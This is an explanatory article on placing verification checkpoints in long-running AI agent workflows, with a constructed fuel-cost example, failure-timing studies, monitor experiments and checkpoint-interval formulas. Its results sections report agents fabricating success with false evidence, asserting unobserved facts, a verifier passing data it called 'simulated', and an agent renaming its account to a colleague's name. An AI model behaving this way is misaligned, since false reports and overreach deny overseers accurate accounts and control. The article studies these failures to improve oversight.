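# Where to place verification checkpoints inside long-running agent workflows

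## What is a verification checkpoint, and when in a run can it happen?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A tool can be a web search, a spreadsheet reader, a command line or a payment service. A run can last for hours, and a mistake at step 12 may have no visible effect until step 200. A verification checkpoint is a point in a run where something tests the work before the run continues or before someone accepts the result. Where a developer places checkpoints affects which mistakes are found and how much can still be repaired.

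### Agents, harnesses and runs

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents the loop of one harness. After setting up the instructions and the tools, the harness assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If the reply is a final answer, the harness delivers it. A tool call is therefore a request, which the harness can inspect and refuse before executing it.

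Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness decides what the model sees, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) goes further and requires an agent harness to have control mechanisms, including verification, alongside the loop, tools and context management. It also separates the agent harness, which acts during the task, from the evaluation harness, which acts afterwards, when a benchmark score can no longer affect the run.

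Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own tool use, and calls a system with a predefined path a "workflow" (many other writers use "workflow" for both). In a predefined workflow, a developer can put a test after step three, for example, because the steps are known in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the developer has to tie the test to a kind of event instead, such as "before any payment".

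A run is one attempt at a task, from instruction to end, and the trajectory is its full record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can end a run by writing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a checker who reads only the trajectory may not discover the error.

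### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

Much product documentation uses "checkpoint" to mean a saved state rather than a test. In Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a checkpoint is a copy of a workflow's entire state that the framework saves at the end of each round of execution so that work can resume later. LangChain uses the word the same way for its similar toolkit, LangGraph. A program that runs step A and then step B leaves four checkpoints, none of which shows whether either step got anything right. In the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic uses the word for the copies of the user's code that the agent saves before each prompt. But Anthropic also writes of agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback, which is much closer to a test.

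The storage sense of "checkpoint" has a long history in computing. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes rollback as a return to a saved state "that existed prior to error detection", and that saved state is the checkpoint. The state only has to predate the detection of the error, so it can easily have been saved after the error occurred. If an agent writes down a wrong number and the system saves its state a minute later, restoring that state brings back the wrong number.

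It is clearer to call the copy "saved state" and keep "checkpoint" for the test. The two work together. For example, LangGraph needs saved state before it can interrupt a run and wait for a person's approval. The approval is the checkpoint, and the saved state only records where the run paused.

### Five moments in one run

In this constructed example, a bus company asks an agent to report how its fuel costs changed over three quarters and to publish the report on the company's website. A spreadsheet lists the actual costs as 1.60, 1.72 and 1.84 million euros, with the budget in the next column. For the third quarter, the agent takes the budget figure of 1.48 million instead of the actual cost. It then computes a fall of 7.5 per cent, when costs in fact rose by 15 per cent, writes a report about the fall, declares the task finished, answers a sceptical question from the finance manager, and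 publishes the report.

The mistake enters at a **tool call**. Before the call runs, a checker can examine the requested file, the arguments and the agent's permission to open the file. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes such checks for an in-car assistant. One compares every argument with the types and values that the tool accepts, and another blocks any call containing an identifier that the agent has never observed. Neither would catch the bus company's mistake, because the request to read the spreadsheet is valid. After the call returns, a checker has the sheet, both column headings and the one number that the agent wrote down. Fixing the mistake at this point only requires changing that number, since nothing depends on it yet.

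A check that takes little compute may still miss the mistake. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses a simple program that tests whether an answer occurs anywhere in what the tools returned. The figure 1.48 does occur there, in the budget column, so this test would pass the wrong answer however early it ran.

**Synthesis** is the stage where the agent combines separate results into a conclusion or a document. Here it compares 1.48 with 1.60 and gets a fall of 7.5 per cent. The arithmetic is right, and a checker who receives only the three numbers and the formula will approve it. But synthesis also puts things side by side for the first time. If the agent has also read a supplier's letter announcing a steep price rise in July, the letter and the number will look odd together, though each looks normal alone. The repair is still small, since it only requires correcting one figure and redoing one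 calculation.

At **presentation** the agent reports its result or declares the task done. A checker can now compare the finished report with the original request, which was hard to do with fragments. By now the wrong figure is in the headline, in a chart and in a paragraph that credits a driver-training course with the savings. The report is still a draft in the agent's workspace, so the company can fix all of it, but someone has to find each sentence that relies on the figure. How well the checker can judge the result depends on what the harness kept. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a recorded trajectory may omit evidence about the final state, and then the verifier can judge only what the agent recorded.

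A **challenge** is a question, after presentation, about whether the result is right. The finance manager remembers the summer's invoices, evidence that no earlier checker had, and asks whether costs really fell. The agent could reopen the spreadsheet, but in the example it rereads its own notes, finds 1.48 there and confirms the report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people who return to an agent's finished work to look for errors. Participants wanted to change the agent's assumptions retroactively, and the paper suggests letting users ask where a statement came from. Until the agent publishes, it can fix an error by the same rewriting as at presentation, but the manager may already have passed the figure on.

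The **commit** is the moment when an action takes effect outside the agent's workspace. The action might be a payment, a deletion, a sent message or, in this example, the publication of a web page. Just before the commit, a checker can see the exact text and its destination, ask whether anyone authorised publication, and open the spreadsheet one last time. A refusal at this point delays publication. After the commit, the company can take the page down and post a correction, but it cannot reach everyone who read the first version.

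In this example the commit comes last only because the company's instructions put it last. If the agent had also copied each figure into the company's shared accounts as it read it, the first commit would have come moments after the misreading and before any synthesis. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the phases of a run and notes that a commit can happen during execution as well as at the end. It also describes a case from a simulated software company, where an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then waited for 81 turns until the run ended. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything in the outside world. Both came before the long wait,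 so a check made when the agent presented a result would have been too late to prevent them.

The other moments can also come at different points in a run. An agent may synthesise several times, and a user may question an interim result. In a handoff, one agent presents its output to another in the middle of a larger run.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) divides time differently, sorting 38 studies by whether verification happens before execution, at runtime or after the run. These categories suit the paper's subject, safety rules for an agent's plans, but they are rather coarse for questions of repair. The misread cell and the false trend both fall under "runtime", and "after the run" covers both an unpublished draft and a page that thousands have read.

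### Four properties of any check

Besides its timing, a check is defined by who runs it, what evidence the checker sees, and what happens if the work fails.

The harness could check the fuel report at presentation in two ways. It could ask the agent to review the report, and the agent would reread its notes and find that everything agrees. Or it could have a separate model that has never seen the notes open the spreadsheet, and accept the report only once that model approves it. The second check is much more likely to find the wrong column, even though both happen at the same point in the run. If an experimenter compared the first check with one that uses the separate model at the tool call, the earlier check would probably win, but the result would show very little about whether checking early is better, because the checker changed along with the timing.

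An independent reviewer, called a critic in some papers, is a separate model or person that checks work it didn't do. A gate is a checkpoint that can block what comes next, but Afoud and Wu use the term only for a check written as ordinary program logic. They call a model that answers a question no program can a "judge". They also define verification more narrowly than most. A component other than the one that did the work must give the verdict, the controlling software must enforce it, each verifier must inspect work at a single level of the specification, and the number of rejections must have a limit, after which the system abstains. An agent that rereads its own report fails the first condition. For comparing timings, it is more useful to count self-checks as checks, though often weak ones, and to record who performed them.

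Published experiments often change several properties of a checkpoint at once. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs, from instructions at the start of a run to review by a separate critic before acceptance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks, gates at completion raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design, and independent review raised it by 5.9 to 9.5. But the completion gates send the agent back to check its own work, whereas the critic is a different model that starts with a fresh context. The checker and the evidence differ as well as the timing, so the results don't show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to timing.

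In a cleaner comparison from the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of a request to recheck the work, one of which came earlier to leave time for repairs. On Terminal-Bench, the later version raised the average score by 4.1 points and the earlier one by 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects, the later version lowered the average by 0.3 points and the earlier one raised it by 4.1. The results for individual models went in both directions, so they are only weak evidence for checking earlier.

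Afoud and Wu's pilot has a similar problem, which they acknowledge. They tested a small model on questions that take four linked lookups. Their two configurations without verification answered none of ten questions, and a configuration with verification answered eight of ten. But the verified system also had "guards", which control the loop (for instance, whether the agent may repeat an action) and don't check correctness. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the guards from that of the gates.

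### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers have long distinguished between failures, errors and faults. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error.

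In the fuel report, the fault is the misreading, the error is the 1.48 in the agent's notes, and the failure occurs when the finance manager receives a report with the wrong conclusion. The word "adjudged" is needed because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause. One could equally blame whoever put two similar columns next to each other.

Many errors never become failures. If the manager had asked only about the first two quarters, the wrong figure would have stayed in the notes and harmed nobody. An error can also pass from one agent to another. If one agent had read the spreadsheet and another had written the report, the first agent's wrong output would have been both a failure of that agent and a fault for the second. On these definitions, a check at the tool call or at synthesis looks for errors before they cause a failure. A challenge comes after the report has reached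 its reader, so it can only limit the consequences.

Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents in much this way, but usage varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 standard, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The error therefore comes before the fault, the reverse of the order above.

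In a failed run, error onset is the step at which the agent makes the mistake that decides the failure. In the example, this is when the agent reads the wrong column. The mistake is a silent error because the tool worked normally and no error message appeared. The first visible sign is the first step at which something observable shows that the run has gone wrong. In the example, this is when the supplier's letter and the falling trend appear together. Lock-in is the step after which the record of the run shows no recovery. Recovery may still have been possible after that step, as in the example, where the finance manager's question could have saved the report.

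## When do errors enter a run, and when can they first be seen?

Researchers who review failed runs step by step usually find that the decisive mistake happened early, well before anything looked wrong. The two most detailed studies of this kind cover single agents working at a command line and teams of agents that mostly answer research questions. Their timing figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often runs fail.

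### Timing in 1,184 failed coding runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses. It kept the 89 tasks that all 21 model-harness combinations had completed, which left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations for every failed run, then two people independently read the whole run and settled the labels. They agreed almost perfectly on the timing labels (weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is full agreement).

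A step here is one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Errors began at a median of step 7, became locked in at about step 12, and first showed visible signs at about step 16.

It is tempting to subtract 7 from 12 and conclude that an agent typically has five steps to repair its mistake. But the median repair window, measured within each run, is one step. Three invented runs show how both can be true:

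| Run | Error onset | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The median onset comes from run B and the median lock-in from run A, so their difference doesn't describe any run. Subtracting the average onset from the average lock-in would give the average window, but this doesn't work for medians. In the real data, the windows vary widely in length. In 39.1 per cent of the failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the mistake. In 43.9 per cent there were three or more steps in between, and in 239 runs, about a fifth, there were more than ten.

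The same caution applies to the study's figure of around ten steps between the decisive error and the first visible sign. This is the difference between the median onset and the median first sign, and the second median covers only runs that showed a sign, so it isn't the typical delay within a run.

Lock-in means only that the run did not recover, so the one-step median describes how soon agents stop correcting themselves. An external checker may still be able to rescue the run much later, though with more work.

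### A failure that stayed silent for 21 steps

One of the runs shows all three moments. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, which is a folder whose changes the program git tracks. Error onset came at step 2, when the agent wrongly assumed that it had moved into the repository. It had run a command that searches for the repository from the current folder, /app, and then moves into it with `cd`. The command printed nothing, and because a successful `cd` also prints nothing, the agent didn't realize that it was still in /app. If such a search finds no repository, this particular command resolves to the folder the agent is already in, which would explain the missing error message.

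At step 6 the agent ran two git commands to set up a branch, again saw no output, and began to build. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step, because the agent never questioned its location again. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page of the site into the wrong folder without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished pages, and git returned an error because the folder was not a repository. By then 21 steps had passed since the mistake and 17 since lock-in.

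Printing the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3, when there was nothing to undo. It would also have exposed it at step 15, but by then there would have been a half-built site to move. The first visible sign came as late as step 23 only because no earlier step visibly depended on the agent's location. So the first visible sign marks when an error shows up without a check, and a check for the right thing can find it earlier.

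### What causes the decisive errors

In 57.9 per cent of the failures, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Most of these cases are false premises, where the agent acts on an unverified assumption; they account for 30.7 per cent of all failures. In another 14.9 per cent, the agent neglected an explicit task requirement. Missing knowledge or skill explains 32.8 per cent of failures, and external obstacles explain most of the rest. Misused information is the largest category for every combination of model and harness, though its share ranges from 44 to 80 per cent.

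A false premise can also undermine the agent's own checks. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared with certain access rules. It first tried to use `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and learned that the machine didn't have it. Its next command evidently created the folder without `sudo`, but the same line then called `sudo` for something else and produced the same error message. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder under its home directory. At the end, it checked the access rules on that folder and found them all correct, although the folder was in the wrong place. Because the check relied on the same false assumption as the work, it was very unlikely to reveal the mistake.

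Only 18 per cent of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 28 per cent, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in 24 per cent it kept repairing the wrong problem. In 26 per cent of failed runs, the agent fabricated success by claiming a result and backing it with false evidence. Of these fabrications, 84 per cent began at or after lock-in, with the median exactly at the lock-in step. Fabrication in these runs was mostly a response to being stuck. This is a problem for a checkpoint at presentation, because the agent's account of its work is least trustworthy in the runs that most need checking.

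### Can a monitor spot the failure as it happens?

Annotators work with hindsight, so Zhao and colleagues tested how much a live monitor could find. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run, cut off at various points, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. Along with these steps, the monitor got only the task's name in one version, and the name and core requirements in the other.

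The monitor's alarms were correct 82 per cent of the time (its precision), but it flagged only 18.2 per cent of locked-in runs with the task name alone and 28.8 per cent with the requirements (its recall). It also rarely gave advance warning, flagging only 3.7 to 8.7 per cent of failures before lock-in. The median alarm came at lock-in itself.

Giving the checker the requirements helped much more with some types of error than with others. Recall barely moved for obstacles in the environment, from 38 to 42 per cent, because the trouble shows in the agent's behaviour anyway. It rose from 3 to 22 per cent for neglected requirements and from 15 to 32 per cent for false premises. Without the requirements, a checker has little way to tell that an agent is competently building the wrong thing. Both versions of the checker read the same runs at the same points, so the improvement comes entirely from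 the requirements. A developer who finds that an early check misses most errors should therefore look at the checker's inputs before moving the check.

The test probably makes live checking look harder than it has to be. The monitor had to judge whether a run could no longer recover, which is a stranger question than whether the agent has made a mistake it hasn't fixed. The monitor also could only read the record. In the website run, if it had been able to run one command of its own, it could have found out which folder the agent was in.

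### How far the coding results carry over

The researchers collected their runs from May 2025 onwards, so the models are old, and none of the 21 combinations solved more than 45 per cent of the tasks. The median of 27 steps is also short compared with a run that lasts for hours. The researchers left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, which may have removed some of the longest failures. The step 7 figure will not transfer to other agents, but the order of events, with the mistake well before its first sign, seems more likely to.

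Newer models still make silent errors. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,350 attempts at a planning benchmark in which agents look up values and enter them into a grid. The runs selected from these were by gemini-3.7-flash and gpt-5.6-luna. In 1,074 of the attempts the agent declared itself done, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that a tool had earlier confirmed as set. The confirmation meant only that the tool had stored the value, so nothing in it would have alerted the agent to the error.

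### Ninety-five failures in teams of agents

Wang and colleagues, cited earlier, read 95 failed runs from two public corpora. Nearly all come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and tools. Of the 184, 58 use Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder. In the other 126, a manager uses a tool called CaptainAgent to assemble a team of experts named for their roles. For each Who&When run, a person has labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

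The remaining seven runs come from a corpus built around MAST, a taxonomy that groups 14 ways multi-agent systems fail into flaws in the specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. MAST labels describe symptoms, which are a poor guide to where to place a check. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but the failures in those runs had five kinds of origin. In some runs the verifier approved an invented fact, and in others it approved a solution to the wrong task after a handoff had garbled the question. Checking the source of each fact would help with the invented facts but not with the garbled question.

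Faults also entered early in the Who&When runs, at a median of 18% of the way through. That is step 2 of a ten-step run, which is about the median length for CaptainAgent. Most faults entered while the agents were planning or carrying out an action. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' own understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts, or a belief about what a web page showed. In 13 runs, the fault entered before any work on the question began, usually because the manager gave its team a distorted version of the question.

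This origin differs slightly from error onset in the coding study. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, whereas the human labels in Who&When mark the step whose correction would have prevented it. The two coincided in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 runs the origin came earlier than the labelled step, by a median of three steps, typically because the labelled step acted on a wrong assumption already in the plan. In the other 11 it came later.

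Finding the step where a run went wrong is hard, even with the complete record. The best automatic method on Who&When identifies the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. In another corpus that Wang and colleagues review, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in under a third of the 2,518 annotated runs.

The two studies define fabrication differently, so their findings about when it occurs do not necessarily conflict. In Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, fabrication means false evidence of success, and it appeared mostly at the end of the chain. In Wang and colleagues' team runs, it includes any fact or search result that an agent asserts without having observed it, and even a placeholder passed to a tool as if it were a real file path. Fabrication of this kind can easily come first, and it started the failure in 26 per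 cent of the runs in their sample. The share was far higher in the CaptainAgent teams (39 per cent) than in Magentic-One (7 per cent).

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended or delivered its wrong answer. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error entered. In 60 of the 68 (88 per cent), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

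In a third of these failures, the evidence a check needed was already available when the mistake was made. This is encouraging for checkpoint placement, because early checks would have been pointless if the evidence had typically arrived only at the end.

For each run, Wang and colleagues then identified which kinds of control would have detected the deviation and been able to act on it. Several kinds could qualify, and they marked the most direct one.

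| Control | Would have reached | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents left unused | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract that fixes goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Check of a belief against the environment before acting on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule that stops loops and stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Requirement that every stored fact carries its source | 36 (38%) | 20 |
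| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy rules applied to each action | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the output | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Enforced protocol for handoffs and messages | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The controls rank quite differently across the columns. A judge reaches the most failures, but the most direct remedy is more often a requirement that facts carry their sources, because it would have rejected an invented fact when an agent tried to store it. Several controls belong at a particular point in the run. A contract comes before the first step, a source requirement applies whenever something enters memory, and a check against the environment comes just before an action. The judge has no fixed point, so its 74 per cent figure doesn't show when it should run.

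The 74 per cent figure also deserves some suspicion. The judge in the table is defined as reading the neglected evidence, and 72 per cent of the runs contained contradicting evidence, so the first figure nearly restates the second. A real judge might overlook the same evidence the agents did. Nobody reran the tasks with any of these controls in place, so the table records opinions about what would have helped.

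Those opinions, like all the annotations, come from Claude, with one instance reading each run. The only measure of agreement with human annotators is the indirect comparison with the decisive steps, where the two were within one step of each other in 59 per cent of runs. The selection followed annotation batches, was not random, and left out the longest records. No run in the sample changed anything in an outside system, so the study provides no evidence about errors at commit, where the timing of a check probably matters most.

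### Answers that no agent gave

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the model provider's content filter reject a request from the orchestrator. The program then crashed out of its loop, and the experiment's script printed a final answer that none of the agents had produced. They searched all 184 Who&When records for this pattern using a text scan, which needs no judgement by a model. The crash occurred in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. Of those 26 runs, 25 ended with an answer that no agent had produced.

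In 21 of those 25 runs, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer. Those agents may well have made real mistakes earlier, but the answer that was scored came from the harness, so a checkpoint that inspects only the agents' messages would have missed it. A check at presentation has to start by establishing where the answer came from. The crashes also affect the study's figures, because 55 per cent of the Magentic-One runs in the sample ended this way, and the agents might have noticed more if those runs had continued.

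### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

An early error does harm when later work depends on it, and it may also make further errors more likely. In the simplest model of a long run, every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, so the chance of completing $N$ steps without an error is $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at step 69. If a mistake lowers $p$ for the steps that follow, those steps will fail more often than this model predicts, and removing the mistake early has the added benefit of making later errors less likely.

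Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether $p$ stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

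Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Length alone also lowered accuracy somewhat, but large models largely overcame that. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors. Large models still got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

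Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This matters because most current agents run on reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues also had models recheck their total at every turn, the most frequent self-check possible. Rechecking helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

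Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that is closer to an agent's work than adding up numbers. On its own, the model succeeded in 40.1 per cent of runs without failed actions, and in 6.7 per cent of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 per cent of the record. Harder tasks produce more failed actions, however, so this gap doesn't show that the failed actions caused the lower success rate.

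For a controlled comparison, they paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. The model then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. Success dropped by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of equal length also lowered success, by 0.9 to 5.9 points, which leaves a loss of 1.9 to 3.8 points due to the failures themselves. This effect is real but small compared with the 33-point gap in the natural runs, so most of that gap must have other causes.

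Effects are larger when a model is asked the same question again with its own wrong answer still in context. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Pigeonholing* that performance dropped by 38 per cent on spatial reasoning problems and 40 per cent on coding problems for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini could reason before it answered, so reasoning apparently does not fully prevent the drop. These models were repeating an old mistake, though, which is different from making more mistakes on new steps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models acting as agents, whose most likely next action after a failed tool call is often the same call. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keeping a model's own earlier replies in context, right or wrong, lowered GPT-4o-mini's success from 0.896 to 0.688,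 while the drop for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant.

A harness should not simply delete errors from the record, because although an error there can mislead a model, it is also the model's only hint that something outside the record needs fixing. Pakhomov and colleagues froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value into the grid, and let gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continue them. When a note truthfully named the error and gave the right value, 66 per cent of the next few unfinished entries ended up correct, compared with 51 per cent with an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead altered the record to show that the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share was 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the unaltered record.

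Agents correct many errors before they do such damage. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, including successful runs, and found that agents corrected 725 of them without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and when an agent visibly recognised its mistake, it usually did so about one step later. This is consistent with the coding study, which looked for decisive errors in failed runs and so selected the ones that agents did not fix; 71 per cent of its successful runs also contained at least one error. Because agents fix much of what they notice within a few steps, a disproportionate share of the errors left for checkpoints to find are silent. Agents are also recovering from more of their errors as models improve. On the desktop tasks where both models made errors,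 Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 per cent of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 per cent.

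## How often should an agent's work be checked?

Every check uses resources, and every step that an agent builds on an undetected mistake wastes them. Checking more often uses more resources on checks but wastes fewer on those steps, so some interval between checks minimizes the total. A short calculation gives that interval under a few simplifying assumptions. Several of these are unrealistic for agents, but each one's effect on the answer is easier to see once the simple case is worked out.

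### The simplest case

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake on its own. A checker examines the work after every $k$ steps. Each check takes as much work as $c$ steps and is never wrong. If the checker finds a mistake, the harness restores the state it saved after the last successful check, and the agent redoes all $k$ steps.

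A segment passes only if all $k$ steps are right, which has probability $(1-e)^k$. With $b = -\ln(1-e)$, this equals $\exp(-bk)$, so the agent needs $\exp(bk)$ attempts per segment on average. Each attempt costs $k + c$. Dividing by the $k$ useful steps gives the expected cost per useful step:

$$\left(1 + \frac{c}{k}\right)\exp(bk)$$

The first factor falls as $k$ grows, because more steps share the price of each check. The second rises, because a longer segment is more likely to contain a mistake. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the best interval:

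$$b - \frac{c}{k(k+c)} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{-c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4c/b}}{2}$$

If an agent errs in 1 per cent of its steps and a check takes as much compute as four steps, the best interval between checks, $k$, is about 18 steps.

| Steps between checks | Average attempts per segment | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.55 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
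| 30 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| 200 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

Checking an agent's work after every step takes up about four fifths of the spending. When the only check comes after 100 steps, 63 per cent of attempts fail and the agent has to start over.

Checking at any interval between 10 and 30 steps costs at most 6 per cent more than checking at the best interval, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough. For example, if a developer estimates that the agent errs in 2 per cent of steps when the true rate is 1 per cent, they will check every 12 steps, which adds less than 3 per cent to the minimum cost.

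When mistakes are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is close to $\sqrt{c/e}$, which is 20 steps in this example. A check that takes four times as much work therefore roughly doubles the interval. Agents that make fewer mistakes need fewer checks, but the interval grows more slowly than the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent only lengthens the best interval from 18 steps to 61.

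### A test with GPT-6 Astra

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula and tests it on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each multiplying a large number by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the last 16 digits. It made a mistake in 4.9 per cent of steps. At that rate, 45 per cent of unchecked chains should be correct, and 51 of 100 were.

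The researchers then supposed that a perfect check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps. For each case, the formula correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would need the least total work: 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. For a check equal to one step, made every four steps, it predicted that the chain would take 24.4 steps of work in total, and the measured total was 24.2. In a separate comparison on 100 new chains, the researchers applied a selection rule they had fixed beforehand, which gave an interval of four steps. Of the policies that met their reliability target, this one needed the least work, and one chain failed under it.

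These results confirm the arithmetic in very favourable conditions. The checker was a program that could combine the constants and calculate the right answer directly, which is seldom possible for real work. Even here, the model made far more mistakes on some numbers in the chain than on others.

The formula also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however long the segment is. This is roughly true of a test suite, which runs on the finished state, but not of a reviewer who reads every step. If reading takes $v$ units of work per step and the check has no fixed overhead, the work per useful step becomes $(1+v)\exp(bk)$, which rises with $k$. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that the best interval is then a single step. With no fixed overhead to spread across steps, waiting only adds to the work the agent may have to redo.

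Most reviews take a fixed amount of work as well as some work per step, because reviewers need to read the task and open the files before they can judge anything. The square-root rule then applies again, with the fixed work divided by one plus the reading work per step. If the fixed work equals 4 steps and reading adds 0.2 per step, the best interval is about 17 steps instead of 18. If the reviewer rereads the whole run at every check, longer intervals are better, because an average check covers about half of the run, which acts like a large amount of fixed work.

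### Saving state and silent errors

The square root goes back to a two-page paper about mainframes. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), worked out how often a long computing job should save its state in case the machine crashes. Suppose saving takes time $C$, crashes come every $\mu$ on average, and the job does an amount of work $W$ between saves. The job spends a fraction $C/W$ of its time on saving. Each crash destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further fraction $W/(2\mu)$. The sum is smallest when the two are equal:

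$$W = \sqrt{2C\mu}$$

Young's own IBM 360/50 took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, which gives an interval of 21 minutes.

*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined the formula for machines that fail so often that a second crash can interrupt the recovery from the first. In the refined version, restart time adds to the total time but does not affect the best interval. The result is usually called the Young/Daly formula.

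Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once, which is precisely what fails to happen with a silent error. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), describe the usual remedy, which is to run a check costing $V$ just before every save. A silent error then costs the whole interval instead of half, because it stays hidden until the check however early it occurred. The second fraction becomes $W/\mu$, and the best interval becomes

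$$W = \sqrt{\mu(V + C)}$$

An agent that errs in 1 per cent of steps makes a mistake every 100 steps on average. If checking and saving together take the equivalent of 4 steps, this gives an interval of 20 steps between checks, the same as the approximation from the simple case.

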